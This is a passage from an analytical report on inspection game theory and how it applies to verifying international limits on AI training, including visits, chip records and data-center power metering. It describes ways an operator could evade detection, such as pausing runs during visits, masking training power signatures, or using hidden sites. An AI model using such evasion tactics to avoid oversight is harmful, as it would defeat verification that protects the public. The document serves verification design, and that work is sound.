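Unlike the smugglers in the strait, who must cross eventually, a state considering a violation can decide against it. In Dresher's 1962 game, the operator can violate once or not at all. It sees each inspection and decides in every period whether to violate now or wait. The operator's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying throughout.

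We can solve the game by working backwards from the end. Let V(L, k) be the operator's expected payoff with L periods and k inspections left. If no inspections are left, the operator can violate safely, so V(L, 0) = 1. If the inspector can inspect in every remaining period, the operator complies, so V(L, L) = 0.

Take two periods and one inspection, which the inspector uses in the first period with probability q. The operator's expected payoff is

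- 1 − 2q, if it violates now
- q × V(1, 0) + (1 − q) × V(1, 1) = q, if it waits.

The inspector makes these equal with q = 1/3, which gives V(2, 1) = 1/3. This value then goes into the calculation for three periods. Violating now again gives 1 − 2q, and waiting gives

q × V(2, 0) + (1 − q) × V(2, 1) = q + (1 − q)/3.

These are equal at q = 1/4, and V(3, 1) = 1/2. The inspector therefore comes in the first period with probability 1/4. If it does not, it comes in the second with probability 1/3, so the overall probability of a second-period inspection is 1/4. That leaves a probability of 1/2 for the third period.

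An operator that has to violate would face a 1/3 chance of inspection in each period and have an expected payoff of only 1/3. The option to comply raises the payoff to 1/2, because the operator can wait for the visit, violate safely if it comes before the last period, and comply otherwise. If the visit were equally likely in each period, this strategy would allow a safe violation two times out of three. The inspector reduces this to one time in two by saving the visit for the last period more often.

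The higher payoff overstates the harm to the inspector. When both players follow their best strategies, the operator violates undetected in 62.5 percent of cases, is detected in 12.5 percent and complies in 25 percent. An operator that has to violate goes undetected in 67 percent of cases and is detected in 33 percent. The option to comply mainly replaces detected violations with compliance, which most inspectors would prefer. The timely detection probability also no longer describes the result by itself, because in a quarter of cases there is no violation to detect.

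Höpfinger (1971) generalized the game to a gain of d from an undetected violation and a loss of b from a detected one. If C(L, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of L, and

F(L, k) = C(L, 0) × (b/d)^k + C(L, 1) × (b/d)^(k−1) + … + C(L, k),

then the operator's expected payoff is d × C(L − 1, k) / F(L, k), and the inspector should inspect in the next period with probability F(L − 1, k − 1) / F(L, k). For three visits in 12 months with b = d = 1, the payoff is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for an operator that has to violate. The chance of a visit in January falls from 25 to 22 percent. The option to comply therefore makes less difference here than in the game with three periods.

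The operator's payoff stays above zero however large the penalty b is, which matters for deterrence. The operator risks nothing by waiting, and there is always some chance that the inspector will use up its visits early.

The two games no longer differ when inspections are too unreliable. If β is greater than b/(b + d), the operator gains on average from a violation even in a period with an inspection, so it has no reason to comply and the inspector should return to equal chances. With b = d, this happens when inspections miss more than half of all violations.

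An inspector can avoid running out of visits by fixing only their expected number. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare this arrangement with a fixed number of visits. The inspector could hold a lottery in every period with a k/L chance of a visit, like the daily lottery considered for expected delay. The timely detection probability remains (1 − β) × k/L. With an average of three visits in 12 months, 3 percent of years would have no visits and 5 percent would have six or more. Krieger and Avenhaus warn that fixing only the expected number can require more effort, but they find no deterrent effect when the number itself is fixed.

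### Repeated violations

A state may need several thefts to collect enough material for a bomb. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends Dresher's game to an operator that can violate once in each period and receives a different reward for each success. The theft that completes the series may bring the largest reward. The game is recursive because after each period the players face a smaller version of it, with one period fewer and possibly fewer inspections or planned violations. If the inspector detects a violation, the game ends, and the operator keeps its earlier rewards but incurs a penalty of b times the reward it was trying to get.

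If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the first, second and later successes, the operator's expected payoff is

(r₁ × C(L − 1, k) + r₂ × C(L − 2, k) + …) / F(L, k),

with d = 1 in the formula for F. For three visits in 12 months and b = 1, this counts the first reward at 55 percent of its full value, the second at 40 percent and the third at 28 percent. A later reward counts for less because the operator first has to get away with the earlier thefts.

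Suppose the first two thefts are worth 1 each and the third, which completes the bomb, is worth 10. The operator can expect 3.8 out of a possible 12. If it could take all the material in a single theft worth 12, it could expect 6.6. Storing material in units too small for a weapon therefore helps the inspector even without extra visits.

The inspector's best schedule is the same as in Dresher's game, regardless of how many thefts the operator plans or what their rewards are. The inspector can therefore follow it without knowing how many thefts have already taken place, which it could not learn for the periods it skipped.

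The result requires a penalty proportional to the reward at stake, and von Stengel proves that no other penalty rule would make the schedule independent of past thefts. In the example, the penalty for a state's third theft would be ten times the penalty for its first. Real penalties are unlikely to work like this, because discovering even a small first theft could expose the whole plan and bring most of the sanctions at once.

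The game also assumes that an inspection can find only a violation from the current period. This assumption fits smuggling trips, which leave nothing to find the next day, better than it fits stored nuclear material. An item stolen in March is still missing in June, and a visit then could reveal the theft before the series is complete. The model therefore probably understates what inspectors can achieve at a store. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) models such stores directly and includes a critical time for detection.

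In the versions studied by Sakaguchi and by Ferguson and Melolidakis, the game continues after a detected violation. Von Stengel ends the game at detection because an identified violator would then be watched much more closely, which seems the better assumption for arms control.

### Whether late detection is worth nothing

In all the deadline models, detection one day late counts as a complete failure. This is reasonable when the violator's gain arrives at a definite moment and is irreversible. This rule also keeps the inspector from relying on an average delay that many violations exceed. A required probability of detection within a given time is easy to write into an inspection plan, as the IAEA now does with its performance targets.

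Fixed-deadline models can be criticized because they assign no value to detection after the deadline, yet hardly any deadline is known to the day. The IAEA's conversion times are wide ranges that leave out transport and assembly, so detection shortly after the deadline may still allow other states to act. Even after the first weapon is finished, detection could prevent a second.

One answer to the objection is to treat the deadline as uncertain. The loss from a given delay is then the probability that the deadline has passed. If the conversion of a plutonium compound is equally likely to take any time between 7 and 21 days, detection after 14 days is in time with probability 1/2, and each further day of delay lowers that probability by about 7 percentage points. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the reference period, the probability of missing it is the expected delay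 divided by t0. Minimizing the expected delay is therefore the right objective for an inspector that knows almost nothing about the deadline, while a fixed critical time is right for one that knows it exactly.

Most inspectors are somewhere in between, and the best schedule can depend on fairly small differences in what they believe about the deadline. Suppose an inspector makes three visible visits a year and considers deadlines of one, two, three and four months equally likely. The regular calendar then has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation in time, and the random draw has a 55 percent chance. If the equally likely deadlines are instead two, three, four and five months, the calendar is better, at 75 percent compared with 70.

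Researchers have studied losses that grow with delay for both hidden and visible inspections. Diamond's computational method handles the hidden case. For the visible case, *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes a variant by von Stengel in which the next inspection always finds the violation and the players compete over the detection time. A growing loss also describes a prohibited training run better than a fixed deadline does, because a partly trained model may already be useful and detection after the run ends may still limit how far the model spreads. However, somebody has to decide how much worse each additional week is, and the parties to a treaty may find it easier to agree on a date.

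## How many inspections deter a violation

Even with the best schedule, a violation may be worthwhile for the operator. Most of the timing games leave out the operator's gain from a violation and its loss if the inspector detects it. A model needs both to determine how many inspections would make the operator comply.

### When the gain grows every month

Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the operator gains d for each month that a violation goes undetected and loses b when the inspector detects it. If the detection delay is Δt, the operator's payoff from a violation is

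d × Δt − b,

compared with zero for complying. The operator always loses b in the end, because the full verification finds whatever the interim inspections missed. It therefore complies if the expected delay is shorter than b/d, which is the number of months of gain that the penalty cancels.

Consider a plant that saves €50,000 a month by discharging untreated waste and would have to pay a fine of €100,000. The fine cancels two months of savings. With evenly spaced visits that the plant can observe and that never miss a violation, the expected delay is t0/(k + 1), so the plant complies if

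t0 / (k + 1) < b/d.

With five visits a year, the delay is two months and the plant would break even on a violation. With six, the delay is 1.7 months, and a violation would cost the plant about €14,000 more than it saved. Doubling the fine would reduce the number of visits needed from six to three. If the fine were above €600,000, the yearly full verification would be enough to deter a violation by itself.

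The table shows how many interim inspections a year deter a violation for different penalties.

| Months of gain the penalty cancels | Visible, no misses | Visible, β = 0.3 | Hidden, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| ½ | 24 | 33 | 12 |

Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if the operator's best choice is to comply, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. By this standard, four visits a year to the plant are too few to be effective, while seven deter a violation but cost more than necessary.

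When the penalty is larger than necessary to deter a violation, the inspector has some choice of dates. If the penalty cancels seven months of gain, a single visit on any date between the end of May and the end of July deters a violation, because neither the gap before the visit nor the gap after it is longer than seven months. Kilgour named the set of such plans the "cone of deterrence" in 1992.

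A hidden inspection on a fixed date also deters a violation if the penalty cancels more than six months of gain. Avenhaus and Krieger found this surprising, because a random date is best for a hidden inspection when the operator is certain to violate. If the penalty cancels between 4.4 and six months of gain, only a random date deters.

### When only timely detection counts

With a fixed deadline, the operator makes a single gain of d if the inspector does not detect the violation in time, and loses b if it does. If sanctions would also follow late detection, they reduce d. With a timely detection probability of p, the operator's expected payoff is (1 − p) × d − p × b. This is negative if p is greater than d/(b + d). When every period has the same chance of an inspection, the operator therefore complies if

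(1 − β) × k / L > d / (b + d).

Suppose the penalty is three times the gain d, the deadline is one month, and an inspection misses one violation in ten. Deterrence then requires a 25 percent probability of timely detection. Three inspections a year give a probability of 22.5 percent, so the operator still gains 0.1d on average by violating. Four inspections raise the probability to 30 percent, and the operator loses 0.2d on average, so the inspector needs four inspections a year.

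This calculation assumes that the operator cannot observe the inspections or must decide at the start of the year whether to violate. An operator that can observe them and delay its decision, as in Dresher's game, can violate without risk after the fourth visit, unless a full verification follows in time. If the four visits take place at random month-ends, all of them are over before the last month begins in two years out of three.

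A monthly lottery with a 1/3 chance of a visit solves this problem and keeps the chance of timely detection at 30 percent, but the agency would need to make seven or more visits in about 7 percent of years. The problem does not arise with an operator whose gain grows with the delay, because after the last visit on a regular calendar, only one ordinary gap remains before the full verification.

### False alarms weaken deterrence

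A false alarm may force the operator to stop production while inspectors investigate, and it may damage the inspector's credibility, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Rothenstein and Zamir keep the game zero-sum by counting only the detection delay. A false alarm then helps the operator only by revealing that the hidden inspection is over, which has little effect on the delay. If the inspection misses a fifth of violations, their formula gives an expected delay of 165 days with a false alarm probability of 5 percent and 164 days without false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger consider it unrealistic to leave out the costs of a false alarm, and these costs matter more than what the operator learns from it.

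Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, include these costs in a game where the operator can see the visits and can comply all year. Each false alarm costs the operator f. They assume that false alarms can occur only before a violation begins, so an operator that starts a violation also avoids the false alarms it would otherwise expect.

Suppose inspectors have just left, m visits are still to come, and visits never miss a violation. The operator expects to lose m × α × f if it complies for the rest of the year. It will therefore comply only if the gap before the next visit is shorter than

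b/d − m × α × f/d.

Early in the year many visits are still to come, so the first gaps have to be the shortest. The schedule now depends on the operator's payoffs, which it did not without false alarms. Adding up the longest permissible gaps gives the condition for the whole year:

t0 / (k + 1) + k × α × f / (2d) < b/d.

An additional visit shortens the delay but also exposes an honest operator to another possible false alarm. If a false alarm costs the plant one month of savings, six visits still deter it when α is 5 percent, but seven are needed when α is 10 percent. When α is 20 percent, no number of visits is enough, because the left side of the condition is lowest with ten visits, at 2.09 months, and the fine offsets only two months. With ten visits, the plant could expect two false alarms a year, costing it as much as the fine.

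This result depends on the assumption that an operator faces no further false alarms once it violates the treaty. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that this assumption is not trivial and that some inspection methods would require a different one. If false alarms were equally likely whether or not the operator violated the treaty, they would not affect its decision.

### Choosing the false alarm probability

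In medical and biological research, statisticians usually set the false alarm probability α by convention, often at 1 or 5 percent. An inspector should instead choose α for its effect on the operator. A low α lets more violations go undetected, but raising it exposes honest operators to more false alarms, which reduces the benefit of complying.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive a simple rule for cases in which gains and losses do not depend on when the inspector raises the alarm. With α and β now standing for the error probabilities of the whole year's inspections, the operator complies if

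1 − β > (d + f × α) / (b + d).

Without false alarms, this is the condition for a fixed deadline. False alarms raise the required detection probability, since an operator that may be accused even if it complies has less to lose by violating.

In one example, the penalty for a violation is three times the gain from it, and a false alarm causes a loss equal to that gain. The inspector relies on one measurement with normally distributed errors, and a violation shifts the expected result by 1.5 standard deviations.

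| False alarm probability | Detection probability | Required for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 44% | 26% |

The conventional false-alarm rate of 1 percent would not deter this operator. A rate of 5 percent would, but it would lead the inspector to accuse an honest operator about three times as often as necessary. The inspector should choose the lowest rate that deters, which is just above 1.5 percent.

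Such a value does not always exist. For a single hidden inspection, Avenhaus and Krieger find that the operator may comply whenever α is above some minimum, only when α is within a certain range, or for no value of α. They regard their method of choosing α as mainly theoretical because it requires knowing both players' payoffs.

### Why the inspector should announce its plan

The right α deters the operator only if the operator believes the inspector will use it. If the operator were certain to comply, every alarm would be false, and the inspector would do better never to raise one. An operator that expected this would violate. In related games where the inspector cannot commit to a value of α in advance, the operator therefore violates with some probability.

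The inspector can solve this problem by announcing before the year begins which measurements will lead to an alarm, and binding itself to that rule. It can then no longer ignore a suspicious result, so the operator's best reply is to comply, provided the rule is strict enough. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The idea comes from von Stackelberg's 1934 work on pricing, and Maschler applied it to inspections in 1966.

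The inspector is suited to the role of leader because it can publish its plan, while an operator can hardly announce when it intends to cheat. The inspector has to reveal only the method and the probabilities, not the results of any random draw.

Announcing the plan does not help the inspector in the zero-sum timing games, because their guarantees already hold against an operator that knows the inspector's probabilities. Avenhaus and Krieger report that an announcement also changes little when inspections can miss violations but never raise false alarms. However, these games assume that an agreement fixes the number of inspections. If the inspector could save money by skipping visits, it would be tempted to skip them whenever it expected compliance, and a commitment would again be valuable.

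Such a commitment is easier to keep with regular inspections than with random ones, because outsiders can see whether a scheduled visit took place. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, suggest that a regulator with many firms could commit to inspecting a fixed share of them in every period. The regulator would still choose the firms at random, but anyone could check that it kept its commitment by counting the inspections.

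### Regular or random inspections

Economists disagree about whether inspections should be regular or random, mainly because their models make different assumptions about what an inspection reveals. In Varas and colleagues' model, a regulator inspects a firm whose quality can improve or decline at any time, and the firm's effort affects the odds of each change. An inspection shows only the firm's current quality. The firm cares about its reputation, which depends on the published results.

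Right after an inspection, the firm has little reason to make an effort, because its quality may change again before the next inspection. If inspections follow a fixed schedule, the regulator has to space them closely enough to motivate the firm even then, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs later in the interval. If the chance of an inspection is the same every day, the incentive stays constant and the regulator needs fewer inspections.

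Random timing can substantially reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose the value to the firm of an improvement made today halves for every 8.3 months until the next inspection, and the firm will make the improvement only if it gets at least half the full value. On a regular schedule, the regulator must then inspect every 8.3 months, or 1.44 times a year. If inspections are random, an average of one a year is enough.

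Varas and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the regulator mainly wants information, because a second inspection soon after the first reveals little new. If both purposes matter, the best plan can combine the two methods. After inspecting a firm, the regulator waits a fixed period. When that period ends, it inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times, with the same chance every day.

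Inspections of American nursing homes are typically unannounced but often follow a predictable pattern. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found that the homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival falls and rises with their effort.

Random inspections lose this advantage when evidence of past misconduct remains, as it does in the timing games. If each inspection reveals everything the operator has done and misconduct does not change how long the relationship lasts, regular and random inspections cost the same. Regular inspections cost less if misconduct prolongs the relationship, as when a researcher neglects a funded project and delays the breakthrough that would end the relationship.

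Random inspections are cheaper again if misconduct may end the relationship early. A distant inspection does little to deter a bank from taking forbidden risks, because the bank may collapse first. Similarly, it does little to deter an operator that could complete its violation before the next visit. This fits the earlier result that random visits are better when a regular schedule leaves gaps longer than the deadline.

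Periodic inspections can also be optimal when an agent can voluntarily report its own non-compliance, as Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) found in *Relational enforcement*.

Another reason to avoid predictable dates is that they let the inspected party prepare. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluations of AI developers, warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to select documents or influence its staff. Such preparation would raise the miss probability in the timing models. The proposal allows evaluators to combine periodic reviews, reviews after important changes, and unannounced random checks.

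### If nobody knows the payoffs

All these conditions depend on a state's payoffs, which nobody knows, but an inspector can often choose dates without knowing them. If there are no false alarms and some schedule with k inspections can deter the operator, the regular calendar will do so when inspections are visible, and Diamond's schedule will when they are hidden. The same holds for inspecting with equal probability in every period when there is a fixed deadline and the operator decides in advance.

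Avenhaus and Krieger call such strategies robust because they are optimal whether the operator violates or complies. An inspector can use them without knowing b or d.

Other schedules do require an estimate of the payoffs. In Dresher's game, with three visits in 12 months, the chance of a visit in January should be 22 percent if the penalty equals the gain and 18 percent if it is three times the gain. With false alarms, the best dates depend on f/d, even for a single visit, though the effect may be small. If α is 5 percent, β is 0.3 and a false alarm costs one month of gain, the best date for a single visible visit moves forward by less than a day.

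The number of inspections needed for deterrence always depends on the operator's payoffs, but the inspector can instead calculate which operators a given number would deter. With a 30 percent chance of timely detection, an operator complies if its loss from detection is more than 2.3 times its gain from success. At 50 percent, the loss has to exceed the gain, and at 90 percent, only a ninth of the gain. Officials may find it easier to judge whether a state meets such a threshold than to estimate its payoffs directly.

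Any required detection probability therefore also rests on an assumption about payoffs. An agency that expects a 50 percent requirement to deter every state assumes that each state would lose at least as much from detection as it would gain from success. Avenhaus and Krieger report that administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to apply a common technical standard to states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

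A rough range for the payoffs can still help with planning. If the penalty is equally likely to cancel anything from one to three months of gain, five perfect visible visits a year have a 50 percent chance of deterring the operator. The chance rises to 64 percent with six visits, 83 percent with eight and 100 percent with 11. The inspector can then weigh the cost of each extra visit against the higher chance of compliance.

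Some states may want a weapon so much that no credible penalty would deter them. The inspector does not need to identify these states before choosing inspection dates, because a robust schedule also guarantees the shortest expected delay, or the best chance of timely detection, if deterrence fails.

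## Applying the schedules to data centers

To apply the timing models to AI, an inspector first has to know which parts of each verification method the operator can observe. No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI training, so the detection times below come from calculations and simulations.

### Matching methods to models

A visit to a data center is a visible inspection, because the staff admit the inspectors and know when they leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise visits as deployable now, but adds that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours, directed by a remote auditor, to check that restricted chips are where they should be. These tours can save some travel, but they are also visible inspections because the operator takes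 part.

Satellite images are closer to hidden inspections, since the operator can't tell when analysts study them. But they show buildings and cooling equipment, not computations. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much. Satellites are therefore mainly useful for finding sites.

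Chip records can fit either inspection model. Under Shavit's proposal, chips save copies of the model weights in their memory at random times. Each chip computes a hash of its copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. If the chip sends its hashes to a server the inspector trusts, analysts can examine them on any day without the operator noticing. If the hashes stay on the chip, an inspector has to visit, or the operator has to send the chip to a neutral site.

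Installed sensors, such as power meters, run continuously, so the operator cannot exploit gaps between inspections. The detection delay is then the time analysts need to read the data and reach a conclusion.

| Method | Model | What the delay depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit or live video tour | Visible inspection | Time until the next visit |
| Satellite images | Hidden inspection | Time until analysts study a revealing image |
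| Chip records on a trusted server | Hidden inspection | Time until analysts check a record from the run |
| Chip records on the chip | Visible inspection | Time until inspectors select a chip from the run |
| Installed sensor | Continuous monitoring | Time to read and analyze the data |

### Detection times in the proposals

Shavit's 2023 proposal, an early attempt to quantify the detection delay, aims to catch a prohibited run within 30 days of its end. In one example, an operator with 100,000 H100s runs about 4,000 of them at full speed for a year to perform about 1.3 × 10^26 prohibited operations. Each chip saves a record about every ten days. Inspectors who check around 60 randomly chosen chips a year then have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one record from the run. Because the run lasts a year, however, detection could come 13 months after the violation starts.

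Shavit notes that inspectors can catch a run before it is complete by sampling chips on a rolling basis. If the same operator wants to finish in 30 days, it needs about 49,000 of its 100,000 chips. If any record from an unreported run proves a violation, checking one chip every three days, or about 120 a year, gives a 90 percent chance of detection within 20 days. If the operator used all its chips, it would finish in about 15 days. With ten days set aside for the response, inspectors would have only five days to find the run and would need to check about two chips a day, which is still a small number because a fast run has to use many chips.

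The other main proposals from before 2026 cover what inspectors could check in much more detail than how soon they would find a violation. The summary of Scher and Thiergart's report gives no detection time, and neither does the summary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out the fastest runs. They also expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress, and this applies to Shavit's chip records too.

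*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has a section on timing but gives no figure there either. It separates four moments: when the operator applies the rules, when it commits to a statement of what it did, when the inspector checks that statement, and when enforcement follows, if necessary. Inspectors generally want short gaps between these moments, but operators may prefer long ones because delaying the release of data eases their worries about security. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly argues that, in verification generally, every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. The parties would therefore have to negotiate the detection delay.

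The figures may be missing partly because many proposals rely on continuous monitoring. The control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient gives inspectors ongoing access to the chips, and adds cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. With that much access, there are no inspection dates to choose. But somebody still has to recognize a violation in the data, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how long a response would take after detection.

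### How quickly a power meter could find a run

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives much shorter detection times. The study simulated a meter on a data center's power supply, outside the operator's control. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that serve a finished model to users have no such steady rhythm.

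Their method follows the rhythm even when its tempo changes. If the operator does nothing to hide the run, the method detects it from five minutes of data at least 96 percent of the time, with a false alarm probability of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

With a 1 percent false alarm probability in each five-minute window, an honest facility would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine evidence from successive windows and aim for a false alarm probability of 0.1 percent for the whole observation.

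They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. Only one, greatly varying how much work the chips do between exchanges, defeated the method in most windows. Against the strongest form of this variation, the combined test detected 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. The variation doesn't slow the chips down, but it makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a very small language model, the operator needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

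If these figures held in practice, the choice of inspection dates would matter little at a metered site, since a delay of one day is short compared with most training runs. But the power data are simulated, and the 87 percent is an average over runs whose rhythms Kimpson and colleagues drew at random. An operator that knew the test could try to choose the rhythm that is hardest to detect, so the worst cases matter more than the average. Of the 200 simulated runs, 25 would probably have gone undetected however long the metering lasted. The operator could also install batteries that smooth the power supply, which the study did not test.

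In the simulation, the test and the run start together. A real inspector doesn't know when a run will start and would have to restart the test regularly, because weeks of honest data from before the run would otherwise outweigh the first signs of it. With a restart every day, each honest facility would have a false alarm about once every three years.

An alarm alone doesn't prove a violation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other regular loads can look like training, including bulk processing by a finished model. If a treaty permits small training runs, the meter will detect those too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) notes that an operator can plausibly deny that a technical mismatch is a violation. Inspectors would therefore usually have to confirm an alarm on site, so even with a very fast sensor, confirmation and response would still take days.

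### An illustration with random visits

Site visits need the least new technology of any method, so it is useful to see what they could achieve alone. The numbers here are illustrative assumptions. A prohibited run takes 30 days, and confirmation and response take ten, which leaves inspectors 20 days to detect the run. A year contains about 18 of these 20-day periods. Inspectors visit at the end of k randomly chosen periods, and each visit misses one run in ten (β = 0.1). The probability of timely detection is 0.9 × k / 18.

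| Random visits per year | Timely detection | Loss from detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | More than 4 times the gain |
| 12 | 60% | More than 0.67 times the gain |
| 18 | 90% | More than 0.11 times the gain |

Four visits a year would deter only an operator with much more to lose than to gain. Twelve would be much better, but only if their dates are random. Evenly spaced, they would be about 30 days apart, which is longer than the 20-day deadline, so an operator who can predict the dates could start a run just after a visit and avoid timely detection. Eighteen visits are enough to put one in every 20-day period, so the inspector can publish the dates. The remaining 10 percent chance that a run is not detected in time then comes entirely from visits that fail to detect it.

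The last column assumes that the operator decides in advance whether and when to violate. If the operator can watch the visits first, it may wait until the inspectors have used them all. With four visits, the inspectors run out before the final period in 78 percent of years. A lottery in every period would avoid this problem.

The results depend heavily on the response time. If confirmation and response take 20 days instead of ten, only ten days are left for detection and the year has about 36 periods. Twelve visits then give a 30 percent chance of timely detection, half the earlier chance. An agency might therefore gain as much from faster decisions as from doubling its inspectors.

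A power meter can help inspectors even when it fails to detect the run. If hiding from the meter requires 93 percent more computation, the 30-day run takes 58 days on the same chips. Inspectors then have 48 days to detect it, so about eight visits a year achieve what previously took 18. The operator would still pass a legal limit on computing operations as early as before, but it would wait longer for a model of the same quality. It is unknown whether the 93 percent figure also applies to large models.

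### Runs that pause during a visit

Assuming that a visit misses only one run in ten is optimistic if inspectors can see only what the chips are doing that day, because the operator can pause the run until they leave. A two-day pause would extend a 30-day run to 32 days. With such pauses, the probability that a visit misses the run could easily be 0.9, and even 18 visits a year would have only a 10 percent chance of detecting the run in time.

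More visits are a poor solution because each one has the same weakness. Inspectors need traces of what the chips did before the visit. Shavit's chip records are one such trace. The chips save these records at random times because an operator that knew the times could swap in false weights just before each recording.

If a chip makes one record every ten days on average, a chip that has worked on the run for five days has a 39 percent chance of holding a record of it. If every chip in the facility worked on the run for that long, inspectors who check ten chips have a more than 99 percent chance of finding a record. If only half the chips did, the chance is 89 percent with ten chips and 99 percent with 20. Pausing the run before the visit doesn't help the operator, because the records are already on the chips. The inspectors also have to check that nobody has tampered with the chips, which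 is why Shavit wants physical inspections in addition to remote reports.

Stored readings from a power meter could also show the power pattern of a training run stopping shortly before the inspectors came and resuming after they left. This would not prove a violation, but the inspectors would know which days to ask about.

A prohibited run also leaves traces that inspectors can still find on a later visit, which makes it more like a theft from a nuclear store than a smuggling trip.

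### Records that inspectors check later

Records raise the chance that an inspector will eventually detect a run, but they help with timely detection only if somebody checks them before the deadline. Suppose 12 random visits detect 60 percent of runs in time, and an audit at the end of the year finds 95 percent of the rest. The audit raises the total chance of detection to 98 percent but leaves the chance of timely detection at 60 percent. If a 30-day run starts on 1 March, the audit on 31 December comes nine months after the run ends. By then the operator may have used the model for months and copied it to other places.

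The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, outlines a system for such audits in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Operators commit to their records in advance, and inspectors check a random sample. The evidence can show which hardware performed each of a model's computations, and when. Committing in advance makes it hard for an operator to invent a different history later, but it doesn't shorten the delay in detection, because nobody learns anything from a record before checking it.

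In the example above, an audit of recent records every 20 days would count as 18 inspections a year. Since analysts can sample records without traveling, the audits may be much cheaper than 18 visits. An agency that keeps good records but checks them only once a year has done most of the technical work without getting timely detection.

A late audit can still deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses the idea of a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such an operator complies if the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain from cheating. Inspectors then need to catch only one mistake, no matter when. This assumption fits a company that fears for its reputation better than a state that wants the finished model whatever happens afterwards.

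The fixed-deadline model can include both motives. Suppose the operator gains 10 from a completed run and loses 10 if the run is detected in time. Deterrence then requires a timely detection probability above 50 percent, or 11 visits a year in the example. If a later audit catches 95 percent of completed runs and the operator loses 6 when caught late, the expected gain from a completed run falls to 4.3. The required probability of timely detection then falls to about 30 percent, and seven visits a year are enough. Late detection can replace some visits as long as the penalty still hurts an operator that already has the model.

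### Undeclared sites

All these schedules assume that the inspector knows about the facility and that a final check will find whatever the interim inspections missed. An undeclared site gets neither interim inspections nor a final check, so a violation there can continue until intelligence agencies, satellites or an informant reveal it.

An operator with a choice of sites will use the one where detection is least likely. If the chance of timely detection is 60 percent at declared data centers and 20 percent at a hidden one, raising the chance at declared centers to 90 percent doesn't deter an operator that can use the hidden site. The inspector should then spend additional money searching for hidden sites, provided the search has a reasonable chance of success.

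The search also has to start early. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden data center has a 5 percent chance of discovery each month. It would operate for an average of 20 months before discovery, and the chance of discovery in the first 20 days of a run would be about 3 percent. But if the site took two years to build and the same monthly chance applied during construction, the inspector would have a 71 percent chance of finding it before the run began. An operator that puts chips into an existing building would avoid much of this risk.

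Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared three enforcement tasks and found that detecting hidden computing capacity fails first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. Preventing violations at monitored facilities and keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored ones remain feasible for longer, because inspectors can monitor each known chip individually and only a few companies make advanced chips and their main components.

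Smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that is unusually large for a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use common air-cooled equipment, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter container and has no noticeable external cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

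In the earlier calculations, 10,000 H100s took 29 days to perform 10^25 operations and 289 days to perform 10^26. A hidden site near the limit of detection could therefore break a treaty with a low threshold within a month. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then in about two years the same site could do in a month what now takes ten months.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give a rough upper limit on hidden capacity. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is far too many to reassure an inspector, although nobody has evidence that they are all in one place or held by a violator.

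They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A reader of their online summary, *Is a pause enforceable? New paper out* (2026), stressed the opposite risk, quoting their warning about concealment. The reader added that some supporters of a pause would still allow people to use existing models, which would keep data centers active and make monitoring harder. A power meter might partly solve this problem at a declared site, since Kimpson and colleagues designed their test to distinguish training from such use, but it can't help at a site where nobody has installed one.

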